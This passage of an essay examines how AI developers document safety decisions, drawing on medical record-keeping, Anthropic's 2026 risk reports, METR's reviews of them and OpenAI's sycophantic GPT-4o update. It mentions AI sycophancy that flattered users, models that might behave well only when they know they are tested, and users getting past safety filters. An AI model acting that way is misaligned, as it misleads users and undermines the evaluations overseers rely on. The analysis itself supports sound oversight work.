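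That may be reasonable. If the leadership relied only on the filters in spring, the errors never mattered, and the same sentence would still give the real reason in autumn. If some leaders relied on the errors, the argument has changed, and a reader can't see this from the sentence. The measure doesn't distinguish these cases, but it shows an auditor which sentence to ask about.

The measured amount of reuse also depends on the method. Lining up the two reports and counting every word that appears in the same order, as Rule and colleagues did with clinic notes, gives 24 of 28 words, or 86%. Both methods count "errors that would stop a beginner" as reused, although the word before it changed from "two" to "no", which reversed the meaning.

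A low score can also mislead. An AI model could rewrite the judgment as "Because the system screens hazardous queries, we consider the danger limited", which gives the old reason in new words and scores close to zero. Auditors should therefore also list the reasons in each report and check which are new. That takes longer than running a program, and two auditors may disagree about whether a reason is new, so they should work separately and report how often they agree.

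### Length, reuse and reassurance

Nobody seems to have published such measurements for a series of system cards or risk reports. The closest work is *AdaQE-CG* (2026), a paper about software that writes documentation for AI models and datasets. In its dataset, model cards, which describe individual models, contained almost nothing on safety, ethics or measured performance. Cards for language models made up 88% of the total and were the least complete.

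This is very weak evidence about frontier developers. The cards aren't a series of risk reports from the largest companies, and the paper's completeness measure doesn't show whether a card gives the real reasons for a decision. If anything, the finding describes a different problem from the one in the first prediction, because a nearly empty card can leave out its authors' reasoning without any padding.

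One experienced reader's impression counts against the second prediction. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found almost all of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report meaningfully new. He had been sceptical of the exercise, but changed his mind because the company disclosed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. However, a reader who finds a document informative may not notice a paragraph he last saw six months ago. Running the word comparison on the two public reports would take an afternoon and provide better evidence than his impression.

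The evidence so far contradicts the third prediction, at least at Anthropic. A company that merely repeated a safe phrase would have left its risk rating unchanged. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report put the risk of harmful autonomous actions by its models at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

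The headings in that report also vary. It makes eight claims about misalignment, or 16 counting subclaims, and Anthropic weakened four of the 16 with the word "somewhat". One main claim is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", but none of its four subclaims is stronger than "unlikely". Anthropic could defend this if the subclaims rest on separate evidence, since several moderately good arguments can add up to a strong one. The combined case is much weaker if all four depend on the same assumption, for example that a misaligned model wouldn't behave well just because it knew it was being tested.

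Sixteen headings from one report can't show a trend, though, and words like "somewhat" could become stock wording if they appear unchanged in the next five reports.

### A release that some testers doubted

The best-known example of doubt before a release comes from OpenAI. On April 25, 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users and going along with their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

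In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, OpenAI explained how it had decided to release the new version. The results looked good on its standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to choose between the favourable results and a vague complaint. It relied on the results, and later called this the wrong decision.

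A template with fields for test scores and user trials would have made the April decision look uncontroversial. This gives the fourth prediction a little support, because it shows that staff can have doubts the usual measurements don't capture. OpenAI also conceded that it had included too little about the changes in its release notes.

But OpenAI published the testers' doubt within a week, which is roughly the opposite of the prediction. It did so after the public had noticed the problem, when admitting that some testers had been uneasy was probably less damaging than it would have been on release day. Nobody outside the company knows what its internal record contained in April, and the testers' complaint may have been written down there in full.

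The example also differs quite a bit from a safety decision about weapons or loss of control. The testers hadn't specifically identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. A decision-maker can do very little with "feels slightly off", and testers presumably feel that way about some updates that turn out fine. An honest record would have to include those false alarms too, or readers would think in hindsight that the warning had been obvious.

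Anthropic's 2025 pilot is further evidence against the fourth prediction. The company released an internal review of its risk report alongside METR's external one, so readers could compare the report with internal criticism. In the August 2026 report, Claude, the company's own AI model, reviews the misalignment assessment. Claude's review might catch a bad argument, but it can't show whether any employees objected.

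### What METR could see

The fifth prediction has the most evidence, all of it about one company. One example is the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey, which METR learned about only by corresponding with the company. In the same review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

METR also published a second version of the review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which takes into account the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends that readers use the original, which assesses the report as METR received it. Having both versions is a bit like having a doctor's note with an addendum, since a later reader can still see what was wrong the first time.

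The next dispute was about speed. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, and in November it said that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). According to Brinsa, METR used figures from the report's private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

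The public statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research was true but imprecise, like a doctor's note that a clot "cannot be entirely excluded." A reader would probably not have guessed that "not yet by a factor of 2" could mean a factor of 1.97.

The private version is better evidence of this than METR's estimate. METR had data from later months and more powerful models, so some of its disagreement with the August report could come from hindsight. Anthropic's staff wrote the private and public versions about the same period, so hindsight can't explain why only the private one allowed for a higher figure.

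Readers could find some of this information in Anthropic's other documents, though. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for one of the company's Haiku models had already estimated progress at about 1.7 times the earlier rate, and adding newer internal models raised this to about 1.9. METR's confidence interval for that figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two estimates are hardly different. The internal models still mattered because, he argues, a reader with only the public ones could have explained the data as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

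Anthropic's redactions make the evidence behind METR's own estimate hard to check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redacted material. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on that, so we can't tell whether the answer would have embarrassed the company.

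Anthropic did not immediately comment to the Associated Press. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of carrying out its safety framework, later wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive.

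If commercial secrecy fully explains the redactions, the prediction is correct for a reason unrelated to doctors' notes. Someone could separate secrecy from defensive writing by sorting the redacted passages by whether they would help a competitor, as details of a training method would. A company would look defensive if it had removed many passages that revealed only that a manager was worried.

Evaluators may also write defensively. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. In an earlier review of another section of the August report, Jurkovic and colleagues changed some minor wording after feedback from Anthropic, but no conclusions. These are small things, and METR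 disclosed all of them, but an evaluator who depends on a company's invitation still has something to lose, as a doctor does.

Inside access doesn't always reveal a serious gap, either. METR's evaluators read the unredacted version of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 for their *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and thought the report generally represented the evidence clearly. A count of gaps for the fifth prediction should include reviews like this one, or it will cover only the cases that made the news.

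More fundamentally, many safety records contain little that could turn out to be wrong. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies don't generally make structured, standardised claims about risk that somebody could cleanly verify or falsify (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). She worries that people are talking about auditing before there is anything well defined to audit. Anthropic's numbered claims are a partial exception, but two experts could still look at the same year of events and disagree about whether "somewhat unlikely" was a good estimate.

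### One decision, recorded twice

The invented company's model scored 71% on a biology test and made two errors when biologists questioned it. The company decided to release it with filters. A template might record that decision as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Biology questions | 71% (investigate at 70%) |
| Expert testing | Completed: five biologists, one week |
| Threshold | Treated as reached |
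| Safeguards | Filters active; 1,940 of 2,000 test requests blocked |
| Remaining risk | Low. Safeguards are appropriate. Misuse cannot be entirely excluded. |
| Advisory group | Recommended release |
| Leadership | Approved, 3 June |

Even if every entry is accurate, a regulator who checked the score, counted the biologists and tested the filters would still not know why anybody thought 1,940 out of 2,000 was good enough. The second record covers the same meeting. The last column gives the medical practice that each part draws on.

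| Part | Entry | Medical practice |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive reasons, first | "We treat the threshold as reached because users may learn to correct the model's two errors. Two of the three leaders approved release because the filters blocked 97% of test requests and our biologists judged the other 60 answers harmless. The third, Hale, doubts the filters but expects a rival to release a similar model within weeks. All three wrote down their reasons on 2 June, the day before the meeting." | Moving the assessment and plan to the top of the note |
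| Strongest contrary evidence | "One biologist corrected one of the two errors in an afternoon, using a public search engine. We don't know whether a beginner could." | Listing a diagnosis that is unlikely but dangerous, and explaining its place in the list |
| Named dissent | "Okafor, biosecurity, opposed release. She expects users to get past the filters within a month. Lind, who runs the filters, agreed that they might and offered weekly tests. Okafor thinks weekly is too slow." | Signed notes, and case conferences where colleagues question a decision |
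| What would change the decision | "We will withdraw the model if more than 100 of the 2,000 requests get through in any weekly test, or if an outside tester gets complete instructions for a weapon." | Weed's rule of deciding before a test which result would matter |
| Reused text, marked | "*From the March report, by Lind, rechecked 1 June:* The filters read both the user's request and the model's answer." | Source tags on copied passages |

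Suppose 140 requests get through in a test in August. Under the second record, the company has to withdraw the model or explain why it changed its mind. Under the first, it doesn't have to do anything and could go on describing the remaining risk as low.

Hale's reason is the one a company lawyer would most want to delete, because it is unflattering and a court might take it as evidence that the company released a model it had doubts about. It is also the reason an outside checker most needs to know, because one of the three votes loses its justification if the rival never releases its model. A company might agree to include it in a record for evaluators or regulators but not in one for the public. The public version could also give job titles instead of names, as long as someone outside the company can still find out who Okafor is and ask her whether the entry is fair. It would be even better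 if Okafor wrote the entry herself.

The medical support for these parts is uneven. Readers liked having the assessment at the top of the note, but source tags are still only a proposal, and medicine has no good precedent for named dissent in the ordinary record. The dissent row takes open challenge from case conferences and moves it to before the decision.

The second format can also become boilerplate. After a year, the dissent entry might always be "None", and the entry for the strongest contrary evidence might describe something that nobody at the company worried about. Comparing the record with messages sent before the meeting, as the fourth prediction requires, would reveal the first problem and perhaps the second.

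A company could test the two formats before adopting either. Before the meeting, the leaders would privately write down why they meant to approve the release and what they would do if 140 requests got through. Outside experts would then each read one of the two records, chosen at random, and try to predict the leaders' answers. If readers of the second record came no closer than readers of the first, the extra detail would have made the record longer without conveying the leaders' reasoning more accurately.
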